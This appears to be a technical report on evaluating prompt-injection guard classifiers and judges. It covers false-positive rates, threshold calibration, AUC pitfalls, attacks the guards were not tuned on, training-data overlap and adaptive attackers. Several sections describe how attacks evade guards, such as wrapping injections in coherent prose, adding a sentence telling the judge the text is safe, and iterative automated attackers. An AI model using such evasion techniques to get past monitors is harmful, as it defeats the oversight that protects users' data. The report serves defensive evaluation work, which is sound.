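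Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, therefore compared two types of hard-benign prompt. They took 872 external prompts from three public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, selecting topics such as security, system prompts and model behaviour. The other 600 were curated prompts, written for the benchmark to resemble attacks as closely as possible while remaining harmless. These included explanations of attacks, guardrail designs and fiction. The first author reviewed 200 of the 1,472 prompts and judged 197 harmless. A second annotator, who could not see those labels, agreed on 199 of the 200, so mislabelled attacks are far too few to explain the results below.

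Shire and Kim trained three classifiers on some 27,000 prompts, about half of them attacks. Two were small pretrained language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, and the third was a simpler model that weighs words and word pairs. They trained each one five times and averaged the results. The standard test measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with the detection rate:

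F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

| Classifier | F1 on the standard test | External prompts flagged | Curated prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DeBERTa, 419 harmless examples added to training | 0.989 | 31.0% | 0.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DistilBERT, 419 harmless examples added to training | 0.983 | 39.0% | 1.2% |
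| Word-based model | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |

DeBERTa blocks almost a third of the external prompts despite a nearly perfect F1 on the standard test. The harmless half of that test is mostly everyday requests, and DeBERTa flagged only 1.2% of those. A buyer therefore couldn't detect the problem from the F1 alone.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the external prompts, for any classifier in any of its five training runs. The lowest flag rates at that F1 averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-based model and 27.7% for DistilBERT. In the DeBERTa run they examined, 32% of the hard-benign prompts scored above 0.9, as high as real attacks, so a threshold that let those prompts through would also let many attacks through.

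The word-based model's weights are readable and give some idea of why. Terms such as "system", "disregard" and "instructions" push its score towards an attack. It gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking, which a careful developer might ask for. Phrasing matters too. DeBERTa flagged 59% of external prompts with constructions such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", against 25% of the rest. When Shire and Kim wrapped some hard-benign prompts in JSON, a format many tools use for their results, the model flagged 72% of them.

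The usual remedy is to train on harmless examples that look like attacks. Shire and Kim added 419 of them, and false blocks on the curated prompts almost disappeared. On the external prompts, DeBERTa's results barely changed, and DistilBERT's improvement was too small to be sure of with five training runs. The added examples closely resembled the curated test prompts, so the classifiers probably learned to pass that style of writing rather than harmless security talk in general. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 made no clear difference. Nobody has tested whether examples resembling the external prompts would work better. A vendor who writes both the training examples and the hard-benign test can therefore report almost no false blocks while its customers see many.

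These percentages don't predict how often a guard will block real work. Shire and Kim selected or wrote every hard-benign prompt to be difficult, and they describe the results as stress rates, not deployment rates. The deployment rate depends on the share of inputs that resemble these prompts. If 2% of an application's inputs resembled the external prompts and the rest were everyday requests, DeBERTa would flag about 0.02 × 31.4% + 0.98 × 1.2%, or 1.8% of all inputs. For a security team's assistant, it would flag about 16% if half the inputs resembled those prompts.

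A hard-benign test also cannot replace the replayed tool outputs. ProtectAI's second version flagged 8.3% of the external prompts, but 30.1% and 66.9% of ordinary tool outputs in Liu's test. The larger PromptGuard 2 flagged 10.2% of the external prompts and under 1% of tool outputs. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests would rank the two guards in the wrong order for the other type of text.

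### Most flags are false when attacks are rare

Suppose that an agent reads 10,000 tool outputs, of which 10 carry an injection, and that its guard has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The guard catches 9 of the 10 injections. It also flags 1% of the other 9,990 outputs, about 100. Anyone who looks through the 109 flags will find 9 attacks, a precision of about 8%. In general, if r is the share of outputs that carry an injection and d is the detection rate:

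precision = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

A guard model's flags are less likely to be correct when attacks are rare. Most test sets don't show this because about half of their inputs are attacks. Shire and Kim used DeBERTa's error rates on the standard test to calculate its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, at other attack rates. Precision would be 89% with one attack in every 10 inputs, 43% with one in 100, and 7% with one in 1,000.

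Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about intrusion detectors, which watch computer systems for break-ins. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), a review of that field, reports that most machine-learning detectors still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, with a rare exception near 1 in 1,000.

The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the flags in the example above to be correct. Confirming a rate that low requires over 3,000 benign outputs with no flags, roughly ten times as many outputs as AgentDojo supplies and twice as many as τ-bench does.

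## Measuring misses at a threshold fixed in advance

Lowering a guard's threshold reduces its misses but increases its false blocks. An evaluator should therefore decide how many false blocks users can tolerate, set the threshold to match, and only then count misses. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that the first PromptGuard, at its default threshold of 0.5, flagged 2.9% of benign inputs and caught 22.8% of injections. At a threshold that flagged at most 1% of benign inputs, it caught 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% at a 1% false-positive rate on its own test data, so a vendor has to state which data it used as well as the false-positive rate.

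### Choosing the threshold

The threshold has to come from different benign inputs than the ones in the test. Otherwise the measured false-positive rate will match the target automatically, whatever happens in real use. For the email assistant, the procedure would be:

1. Split the benign tool outputs into a calibration set and a test set. Keep all the outputs from one task together, along with any near-copies.
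2. Find the lowest threshold that flags no more than the target share of the calibration set, say 1%.
3. Freeze the threshold, then run the guard on the test set and on the attacks. Report the detection rate together with the false-positive rate on the test set, which may not be exactly 1%.

The calibration set needs to be large. *PVDetector* (2026) sets its threshold on 100 benign queries, allowing at most 1% false positives. But one flag in 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as 4.7%. With 10 flags in 1,000, the 95% interval is 0.5% to 1.8%. Thresholds can also vary a lot between samples. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) chose a threshold for their company's detector on five different splits of the same data and got values from 0.20 to 0.65.

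Calibration texts should be as long as the ones the agent reads. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a guard that splits a 2,000-word document into 402 windows and flags the document if any window scores above the threshold. If the guard flags 1% of benign windows and the windows are independent, it flags 98% of benign documents of that length. To flag only 1% of those documents, it could flag only about 0.0025% of benign windows.

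A target for misses needs to be paired with a limit on false blocks. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold for a language-model judge that prioritised avoiding misses. On the calibration data, the judge missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of the benign inputs.

### What the area under the ROC curve hides

Many evaluations avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve, often shortened to AUC or AUROC. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest. The area under it has a simple meaning for a randomly chosen injected input and a randomly chosen benign one:

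area = P(injected input scores higher) + ½ × P(scores are equal)

A perfect guard has an area under the ROC curve of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The area gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, including rates that no user would tolerate. Rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so a guard could catch no attacks at those rates and still have an area of 0.99.

One version of the documentation for OpenAI's injection check reports an area of 0.9865 for gpt-4.1-mini, the default judge, but a detection rate of zero at 1% false positives. The test had 1,486 traces with a misaligned action or output, but only 97 benign traces. One false alarm among 97 is 1.03%, so the 1% limit allowed none. A detection rate of zero therefore means that at least one benign trace scored as high as every misaligned one, which can easily happen when a judge gives the same high confidence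 to many traces.

That zero understates the judge's performance. Its precision was 0.9986 at a detection rate of 95%, which works out to about two false alarms. It therefore caught at least 95% of the misaligned traces at a false-positive rate of about 2%. The test had too few benign traces to give a useful estimate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Another version of OpenAI's page has a different table, where gpt-4.1-mini has an area of 0.9930 and catches 98.6% at 1% false positives. This test used 1,000 synthetic traces, half of them benign, so the 1% limit allowed five false alarms. The benign traces in the smaller set all came from AgentDojo runs instead. The check may also have changed, because only one of the pages describes a setting for how many turns of conversation the judge reads. It isn't possible to say which of these differences produced the gap.

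Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two guard scores as comparable only if they use the same dataset revision, labels, metric, threshold policy and test software. By this standard, OpenAI's two results for gpt-4.1-mini are not comparable, because their datasets differ.

Even with more benign traces, reporting detection at a single false-positive rate can mislead. In OpenAI's synthetic test, gpt-4.1-nano caught nothing at a 1% false-positive rate. Its precision when it caught 80% of attacks implies about seven false alarms in 500 benign cases, or roughly 1.5%, so detection rose from zero to 80% within about half a percentage point. Reporting detection at 0.5%, 1% and 2% would show a jump like this.

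A guard with a larger area can also catch fewer attacks at a low false-positive rate. In Lan and colleagues' test of 47,611 examples, a GPT-5.5 judge had an area of 0.897 and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities, had 0.871. At 1% false positives, the judge caught 8.4% of attacks and Jev caught 12.5%. Both detection rates are low partly because nearly all the benign inputs came from PIDS-Bench, which includes many prompts chosen to resemble attacks. Shire and Kim found a similar reversal between their own classifiers. DeBERTa did better overall, but when they measured the area only at false-positive rates below 10%, DistilBERT scored 0.937 and DeBERTa 0.850.

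### Detection at 1% false positives

Liu measured detection at a 1% false-positive rate on replayed tool outputs. The two judges at the bottom of the table also received the user's request.

| Guard | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| PromptGuard 2, 86 million parameters | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% |
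| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Judge, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.3% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.3% |

Horizon-Labs did best on both benchmarks, but the results for Prismor and Sheltron show that a good result on one agent's data may not carry over to another's. The judges did reasonably well without specific training, but keeping their false-positive rate low made them miss many injections. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama judge caught 87.0% of AgentDojo's injections but also flagged 11.8% of the benign outputs.

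Liu chose each threshold on the same benign outputs used for scoring, which favours the guards. The AgentDojo figures are also less precise than they look because their 585 benign outputs are the same 195 texts repeated for three attack templates. A strict 1% limit therefore allows a guard to flag only one distinct text (two would be 1.03%), so the threshold depends on the scores of one or two unusual texts. For the Llama judge, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. The τ-bench thresholds are more stable because a 1% limit on 1,533 benign outputs allows 15 false alarms.

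### Misses by what the attacker wants

An overall detection rate can hide a whole class of attacks that the guard never catches. BIPIA, the benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), plants instructions in emails, tables, code answers and other content, and sorts them into five groups by goal. Liu tested the guards on these groups, again at 1% false positives:

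| BIPIA group | What the attacker wants | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Task-irrelevant | An unrelated task, such as a translation | PIGuard 93%, first PromptGuard 39%, all others 20% or less |
| Task-relevant | A changed answer, for example in code or emoji | Sheltron 87%, Qwen judge 1% |
| Targeted | A specific malicious outcome | Sheltron 88% |
| Passive code | Information about the system | Qwen judge 69% |
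| Active code | A change to the system or its data | Qwen judge 61%, Sheltron 16% |

PIGuard is the exception in the first row because its developers had trained it on BIPIA's own emails and tables. The others missed so many task-irrelevant injections because these look like ordinary requests. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attack types, BIPIA's injected sentences are plain commands. A request for a translation, for example, contains no suspicious wording and asks for nothing dangerous, so a classifier that doesn't see the user's request can't tell that the translation is unrelated to the task.

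The judges had the user's request, but Liu prompted them not to flag ordinary requests between people. A line in an email asking for a translation could pass as one. Liu tried only one prompt, so it's unclear how many of the judges' misses its wording caused.

An unwanted translation does little damage, whereas the attacks Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) studied in *Beyond Instruction Override* could cost money without giving the agent a new task. In one of their 90 cases, a user asks an agent to settle a refund according to the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence might include an instruction to pay $1,074.99, or just a claim that this is the authorised total. The false claim counts as an attack because the user has said that the order record decides the amount.

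Without a defence, direct instructions succeeded in 15.0% of attempts and false claims about the current facts in 18.6%, averaged over five agent models. When Zhang and colleagues added a defence in which a language model finds and removes suspected injections, success fell to 2.4% for direct instructions but only to 12.1% for false claims. A test set of only direct instructions would have made this defence look much more effective than it is.

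### The same attacks with the guard on and off

When the evaluator runs the agent with the guard off and on, the agent's model, the task and the planted text should stay the same. The same tasks should also run both ways without attacks. For each attacked run, the evaluator records:

- whether the planted text reached the guard
- whether the guard flagged it, and whether it flagged anything harmless first
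- whether the attacker's goal was achieved
- whether the agent finished the user's task.

The third item should come from the state of the mailbox or files, because a guard's log can be wrong about what happened. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested an agent that uploads status reports to an approved service. An injection told the agent to add a secret to the report, and a check that looked only at the destination approved the upload. They counted leaks by what the server received. Even then, their automatic check for leaks missed three in one set of runs.

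Two other studies have results for AgentDojo with and without a guard. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reanalysed published runs of 76 tasks with the benchmark's built-in classifier. *CT0* (2026) ran 32 tasks with two fixed attacks and several guards, including two it calls S1 and S2. The table lists their results beside those for the defence that Zhang and colleagues tested on their own benchmark.

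| Guard | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Legitimate tasks completed, off | Legitimate tasks completed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's classifier | 45.7% | 7.9% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| *CT0*, S1 | 16 of 64 | 4 of 64 | 23 of 32 | 13 of 32 |
| *CT0*, S2 | 16 of 64 | 2 of 64 | 23 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Detection and removal (Zhang and colleagues) | 17.0% | 6.6% | 95.3% | 98.0% |

The AgentDojo classifier's false alarms may account for part of its apparent protection. With the classifier on, the agent completed 37% fewer legitimate tasks. If false alarms also stopped 37% of attacked runs before any harm was done, attack success would fall from 45.7% to about 29% even if the classifier never correctly flagged an injection. In one test in *Kairos* (2026), an injection detector kept attack success low, but the agent completed only 0.6% of users' tasks under attack, so attacks may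 have failed partly because the agent did so little.

Running each attack both ways also gives a more precise estimate of the guard's effect. Suppose 100 attacks succeed 30 times with the guard off and 12 times with it on. Twenty of them succeed only with the guard off, and two succeed only with it on, perhaps because the agent took a different path. With b = 20, c = 2 and n = 100:

difference = (b − c) / n

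standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The guard reduces attack success by 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 9.5 to 26.5. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would widen the interval to between 7 and 29.

### How many attacks are enough

The 3/n rule for false-positive rates applies to misses too: at 95% confidence, a guard that misses none of 100 independent attacks could still have a true miss rate of about 3%. With fewer attacks the exact limit, m, is more accurate. It comes from setting the chance of no misses in n attacks, (1 − m)^n, to 5%:

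m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A guard that misses 5 of 100 has a 95% interval of 1.6% to 11.3%.

Test attacks are rarely independent, because many test sets reuse a few templates with different wording or placement. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If each template has k variants and ρ is the correlation between their results:

effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If a test uses 10 variants of each of 10 templates, and results for variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 attacks give about as much information as 18 independent ones. With zero misses, the true miss rate could then still be as high as about 15%. If all the variants of a template succeed or fail together, the effective number of attacks is 10 and the upper limit is 26%. An evaluator who saw no misses can't estimate the correlation from those results, so the cautious choice is to use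 the number of templates as the sample size.

Liu's 2,435 injected BIPIA documents reuse at most 125 attack strings, and the 432 injected outputs from AgentDojo use three templates. Results on these two sets therefore give less information about new attacks than the sets' size suggests. When some attacks get through, evaluators can calculate an interval by repeatedly drawing whole tasks or templates at random from the results, which keeps related attacks together. *Least-Privilege Auditing* does this by task for its main results. It also reports that a language model that could overrule flags released none of 242 harmful actions, and gives an upper limit of 1.6% on the release rate. But those actions came from 76 tasks, so the correct limit is probably higher.

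### Weighting misses by consequence

Leaking confidential mail is worse than producing an unwanted translation, and a report can reflect this as long as it also shows the raw counts. Here are invented results for two guards on the email assistant, with 100 attacks for each goal:

| Attacker's goal | Guard A misses | Guard B misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted translation | 40 | 10 |
| Altered reply | 10 | 10 |
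| Confidential mail sent out | 2 | 5 |

Guard A misses 52 attacks in total and guard B misses 25. If a leak is w times as bad as an unwanted translation, A does better when 40 + 2w is less than 10 + 5w, that is, when w is above 10. Reporting this break-even value lets readers apply their own view of how bad a leak is.

Weighted scores that include false blocks also depend on how common attacks are. Lan and colleagues used illustrative penalties of 1 for a false block, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review by a second model. The systems they tuned to miss under 1% of attacks had an average penalty of 1.35 to 1.39 per input. Blocking everything would have averaged only 0.12, because 88% of their test inputs were attacks. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, blocking everything would average about 1 and letting everything through would average 0.1.

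The raw counts also show how few misses a weighted score may depend on. Guard A scores better only because it missed two leaks while guard B missed five, a difference that could easily be chance. It makes sense to run more attacks for the worst outcomes, because a few misses there can decide the comparison.

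## Testing attacks the guard was not tuned on

A guard's miss rate applies to the attacks in the test set. If developers trained the guard on similar attacks, the rate is a poor guide to how often it will miss later ones. Attack shift is the difference between the attacks developers used to train or tune a guard and the attacks used against it later.

### Four changes to test one at a time

A new attack can differ from those the guard was tuned on in its wording, the content that carries it or its goal, and its author may have adapted it to evade the guard. A guard can handle one of these changes and fail on another, so evaluators should test each separately.

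| Change | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | The phrasing of the planted instruction | The goal, the type of content and the position in it |
| New format | The content around the instruction | The instruction, word for word |
| New goal | What the attacker wants | The type of content, the position and the style of the request |
| Adaptive attacker | What the attacker knows about the guard, and the number of attempts | The goals, the tasks, the type of content and the guard |

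For the email assistant, the starting set might be 100 requests to forward confidential mail, each at the end of a calendar event's description. To test new wording, a colleague who hasn't read them writes 100 more requests for the same thing. To test a new format, the tester moves the original 100 into emails and spreadsheets. To test a new goal, the tester keeps the calendar events but changes the requests to ask for altered replies. An adaptive attacker starts from the original 100 and revises them after seeing how the guard responds.

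The evaluator has to keep the guard's threshold fixed across all attack sets. In real use the guard has one threshold, and its owner can't adjust it for an attack nobody has seen yet. An evaluator who resets it for each set also can't tell whether detection changed because of the attacks or the threshold. New wording and new goals don't change the benign inputs, so the false-positive rate stays the same. A new format does change them, so the evaluator has to measure false positives again on harmless text in that format, using the same threshold.

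### How much each change matters

New wording made little difference in one of Liu's comparisons, where no guard's detection rate changed by more than about 10 percentage points. Liu planted attacks in AgentDojo with three templates, then with five others. Both tests used the same 195 benign texts, so the threshold for 1% false positives barely moved. Prismor's detection rate went from 72.2% to 79.4%, for example, and PIGuard's from 2.1% to 7.9%. However, two of the five later templates were variants of an earlier one, so this was an easy test of new wording.

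Shire and Kim's test of disguised attacks was also easy. They collected 405 attacks that used look-alike letters, digits in place of letters or invisible characters. DeBERTa and DistilBERT each caught about 99% of them, but both had been trained on the same kinds of disguise, so the result doesn't show whether they can catch new kinds.

Changing the format can lower detection rates much more. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025), Mozilla.ai tested open guards on BIPIA's emails and tables, which carry the same kinds of text attack. Sentinel, an open classifier, caught 82% of the attacks in emails and 2% of those in tables. The second version of ProtectAI's guard fell from 58% to 4%, while PIGuard barely changed, from 96% to 94%. Length may explain some of the drops, because a long table can push the planted text past a guard's input limit.

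In a smaller experiment with the second version of ProtectAI's classifier, Biswas found that the harmless prose around an injection, not its length, hid the attack. The classifier gave a set of mildly worded injections an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside documents. Biswas then surrounded such instructions with 600 characters of filler. The average score was 0.007 when the filler was coherent prose and 0.60 when it was meaningless padding.

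Detection also depends on the subject of the text. Shire and Kim tested their classifiers on medical, legal, financial and programming text, with 250 attacks and 250 benign inputs for each subject. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks in medical, legal and financial text but only 43.5% in programming text, so its 86% average understates detection in the first three subjects and greatly overstates it in programming. It also flagged about 25% of benign legal text, though this varied widely between training runs. A language model wrote the attacks for each subject, so these results can't separate the effect of subject from the effect of wording.

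Biswas's results can be used to compare attacks with different goals, all placed at the end of documents from the same pool. The larger PromptGuard 2 missed 22% of attacks that inserted scams or misinformation and 69% of attacks that changed the form of the answer. The two groups unavoidably differ somewhat in wording too, because a request for emoji can't be worded like a scam.

### Rankings that did not carry over

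Buyers often choose a guard by its rank on a public benchmark. Liu checked whether ranks on BIPIA, AgentDojo and τ-bench agreed, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs of guards in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Across fifteen guards, the correlation in detection at 1% false positives was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. Ignoring ties, a buyer who used BIPIA to pick the better of two guards for AgentDojo would be right about half the time. A buyer who used AgentDojo to pick the better guard for τ-bench would be right about 64% of the time. None of the correlations was statistically significant, though with only fifteen guards a moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

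| Guard | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Prismor and Sheltron swapped places between the two agent benchmarks, but Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender did well on both.

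The rankings on AgentDojo and τ-bench disagreed even though Liu reset the threshold on each benchmark. The comparison can't show why, because the benchmarks differ in several ways. AgentDojo returns YAML, while τ-bench returns JSON. Different people also wrote the two sets of attacks, which appear in different places, such as product names in τ-bench.

### What the guards had already seen

A training-data audit checks whether a benchmark's texts appear in the data that developers used to train a guard. Developers had published enough information for such an audit for only two of Liu's fifteen guards.

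PIGuard's developers released their training data. Liu searched it for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of every clean BIPIA document, ignoring differences in spacing and capitals. The data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of its clean emails.

PIGuard's training data contained none of the attacks in BIPIA's test half. PIGuard still caught 95.1% of them, against 97.9% when Liu included both halves, so familiarity with particular attacks explains little of its score. However, the two halves come from the same source and appear in the same kinds of document. An audit that checked only the test attacks would have found no overlap and missed this similarity.

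Another comparison tests whether having seen an attack's wording in training helps a guard catch it in a new setting. Liu's τ-bench attacks came from InjecAgent, a benchmark with 62 attack instructions. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of them, but as short standalone prompts. In τ-bench's outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections that used one of those 53 and 55.8% of those that used one of the other nine. Having seen the wording gave no visible advantage, but with only nine unseen attacks, the comparison could miss a moderate one.

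Horizon-Labs' developers published the script that assembles their training data. Liu searched the five source datasets that contain agent or tool-output injections and found no attacks from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent. The datasets did contain other injections planted in documents and tool responses, which resemble what the guard screens in an agent. Liu concludes that guards work on inputs similar in form to their training inputs.

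That fits PIGuard and Horizon-Labs well, but not all guards. Sheltron caught only a fifth of AgentDojo's injections, although its developers also trained it on agent inputs. Prismor, trained on ordinary prompts, caught nearly three quarters. Liu attributes Prismor's result to the blunt commands in AgentDojo's templates, which resemble those in direct attacks. If so, an attack's wording also affects detection. Training one classifier several times on the same attacks, in a different format each time, would be a cleaner test.

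The audit also changes how to read Mozilla.ai's results, because the test was close to PIGuard's training data. Mozilla.ai had presented the test as outside what the guards were built for, and concluded that PIGuard was a strong guard against indirect injection. Liu confirmed PIGuard's high detection rate on BIPIA, but that result doesn't carry over to agents in general.

Mozilla.ai also judged PIGuard permissive enough to let benign prompts through. The benign examples came from the WildGuardMix dataset rather than from BIPIA's clean emails and tables. PIGuard flagged about a quarter of these examples, as calculated from its precision and detection rate. Liu, however, measured a false-positive rate of 0.2% on BIPIA's clean documents. An audit should therefore cover the benign texts as well as the attacks.

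### Misses that score as safe

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas set the three classifiers' 1% thresholds on a collection of direct attacks and harmless prompts, then used them unchanged on four other sets. One contains jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. The last contains only harmless prompts that use words common in attacks. Each cell gives the share of attacks missed and, in brackets, the share of harmless inputs flagged.

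| Test set | ProtectAI, second version | PromptGuard 2, 86 million | PromptGuard 2, 22 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks (used to set the threshold) | 54.8% (1.0%) | 53.2% (1.0%) | 83.7% (1.0%) |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% (1.3%) | 1.0% (16.6%) | 8.3% (19.6%) |
| Scams and misinformation in documents | 65.0% (39.7%) | 21.7% (14.5%) | 90.0% (2.7%) |
| Changed form of answer, in documents | 69.3% (39.7%) | 69.3% (14.5%) | 96.7% (2.7%) |
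| Harmless prompts with attack words | – (46.0%) | – (19.2%) | – (13.0%) |

Miss rates range from 1% to 97%, and the guards miss more than half of the attacks even on the set used to choose the threshold. They do best on jailbreaks, although a simple classifier could distinguish jailbreaks from the direct attacks almost perfectly. Measuring how different new attacks look therefore cannot replace testing the guard on them.

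Biswas also measured how safe the missed attacks looked to the guard. If p is the guard's score for an attack, then

severity = average of (1 − p) over the missed attacks

Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with at least ten misses. This is partly because a missed attack scores below the threshold, so severity can't be lower than 1 minus the threshold, and the thresholds were only 0.004 to 0.028. For the larger PromptGuard 2, severity couldn't be below 0.996.

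The scores on all attacks, caught or missed, are better evidence because they don't depend on the threshold. On attacks that changed the form of the answer, the average score was about 0.003 for the larger PromptGuard 2 and about 0.15 for ProtectAI's classifier. Most of these attacks would also have passed at the usual threshold of 0.5.

This is a problem for systems that block high scores, pass low ones and send uncertain cases to a person. If a person reviewed everything that scored between 0.2 and 0.8, nearly all the missed attacks in Biswas's tests would pass without review, because their average scores were between about 0.001 and 0.007. Lowering the bottom of the range doesn't help much. At a threshold of 0.004, the larger PromptGuard 2 flags 14.5% of harmless documents and still misses 69% of the attacks that change the form of the answer. Biswas didn't test human review, but to find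 those missed attacks, reviewers would have to read many more harmless documents with equally low scores.

Resetting the threshold is still useful for diagnosis, as long as the evaluator reports those results separately. When Biswas reset ProtectAI's threshold to flag 1% of harmless documents, the guard missed 98–99% of the attacks embedded in documents, because attacks and harmless documents had similar scores. At the frozen threshold, a judge using Qwen2.5-7B missed 80.5% of the attacks that changed the form of the answer. But it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents and had an area under the ROC curve of 0.91, so a lower threshold could improve it, whereas ProtectAI's classifier would need different training.

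### Attackers who adapt to the guard

The attacks so far were written without regard to the guard under test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead built attacks against each of 12 published defences, four of which were guards: ProtectAI's classifier, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

Nasr and colleagues used an automated attacker that received the guard's score and decision after each attempt and used them to improve the next one. They assumed a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break a defence at all, not how much computing that would take. The attack success rate was above 90% for ProtectAI's classifier, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% for PIGuard. An attack counted as a success only if it got past the guard and also worked on the model behind it.

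More than 500 people also took part in an online competition against the defences. Even in the strictest setting for guards, they produced 123 successful injections. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated attacker succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is safe.

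PIGuard's better result doesn't necessarily make it the better guard, because a guard that flags more inputs of every kind is harder to get past. Nasr and colleagues note that the guards already had higher false-positive rates than the other defences, and PIGuard also raised many false alarms in Liu's tests. Comparing guards against an adaptive attacker requires equal false-positive rates, as it does with fixed attacks.

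The attacker's knowledge of the defence can change the result. MELON, another defence in the study, runs the agent a second time with a different request and flags a tool output if the agent makes the same tool calls both times. Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and in 95% when the attacker did. Someone attacking a company's email assistant would rarely see the guard's score, but ProtectAI's classifier, PIGuard and PromptGuard can all be downloaded, so an attacker who learns which one the company uses can practise on a private copy without alerting the company.

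An attacker's effort matters at least as much. Biswas's rewriter, which tried only four versions of each injection, raised ProtectAI's miss rate from 64.8% to 86.8%. Even after rewriting, only about one injection in six both passed the guard and worked on the model. Nasr and colleagues reached a success rate of over 90% against the same developer's guard with an attacker that aimed to defeat the guard and the model together. The two studies used different models and goals, so effort alone does not explain the gap. Still, the phrase "tested against adaptive attacks" could describe either study, so it is not enough to show how hard the attacker tried.

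When Biswas added a sentence to each attack telling the judge that the text was safe, the judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The same sentence made the classifiers catch far more attacks, because it resembled an injection. An adaptive test should therefore include attacks designed for the type of guard being tested.

Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly tested agent models rather than guards:

- *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary software that checked replies before delivery had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The attacker was after secrets that the testers had planted, and software can probably search for a known secret more easily than for confidential mail in general.
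- Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), let an attacker revise its approach over several rounds in 21 scenarios. Counting only the first attempt gave a success rate of 0–1%, so a one-attempt test would have shown almost no risk before the attacker had adapted at all.
- *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks from Gray Swan's human competitions now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. A group of cooperating AI agents still found injections that worked on most of the strongest models.

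Researchers disagree about whether adding more guards would help. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that several guards relying on different signals are harder to get past than one improved guard. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several guards combined. The guards they describe in detail are all similar classifiers, so the result leaves open whether a more varied combination would hold up better. Nasr and colleagues still consider guards useful against unsophisticated attackers.

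### A form for reporting the results

The report should give each change its own row. Here is an example with invented results for the email assistant:

| Change | Source of the attacks | Found in training data | Attacker's knowledge | Attempts | Attacks missed | Benign outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Public benchmark, 2024 | 71 of 100 | None | 1 each | 6 of 100 | 10 of 1,000 |
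| New wording | A colleague, 2026 | 0 of 100 | None | 1 each | 15 of 100 | 10 of 1,000 |
| New format | The benchmark attacks, in spreadsheets | 71 of 100, none in spreadsheets | None | 1 each | 48 of 100 | 60 of 1,000 |
| New goal | A colleague, 2026 | 0 of 100 | None | 1 each | 55 of 100 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Adaptive attacker | Revised benchmark attacks, 40 goals | 28 of 40 starting texts | Guard's score | 50 per goal | At least one miss for 36 of 40 goals | 10 of 1,000 |

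The average miss rate over the first four rows is 31%, but none of the four is close to that figure, and the average would change if the evaluator added more familiar attacks. The attacker had 50 attempts at each goal in the last row, so that row is measured per goal and can't be averaged with the others.

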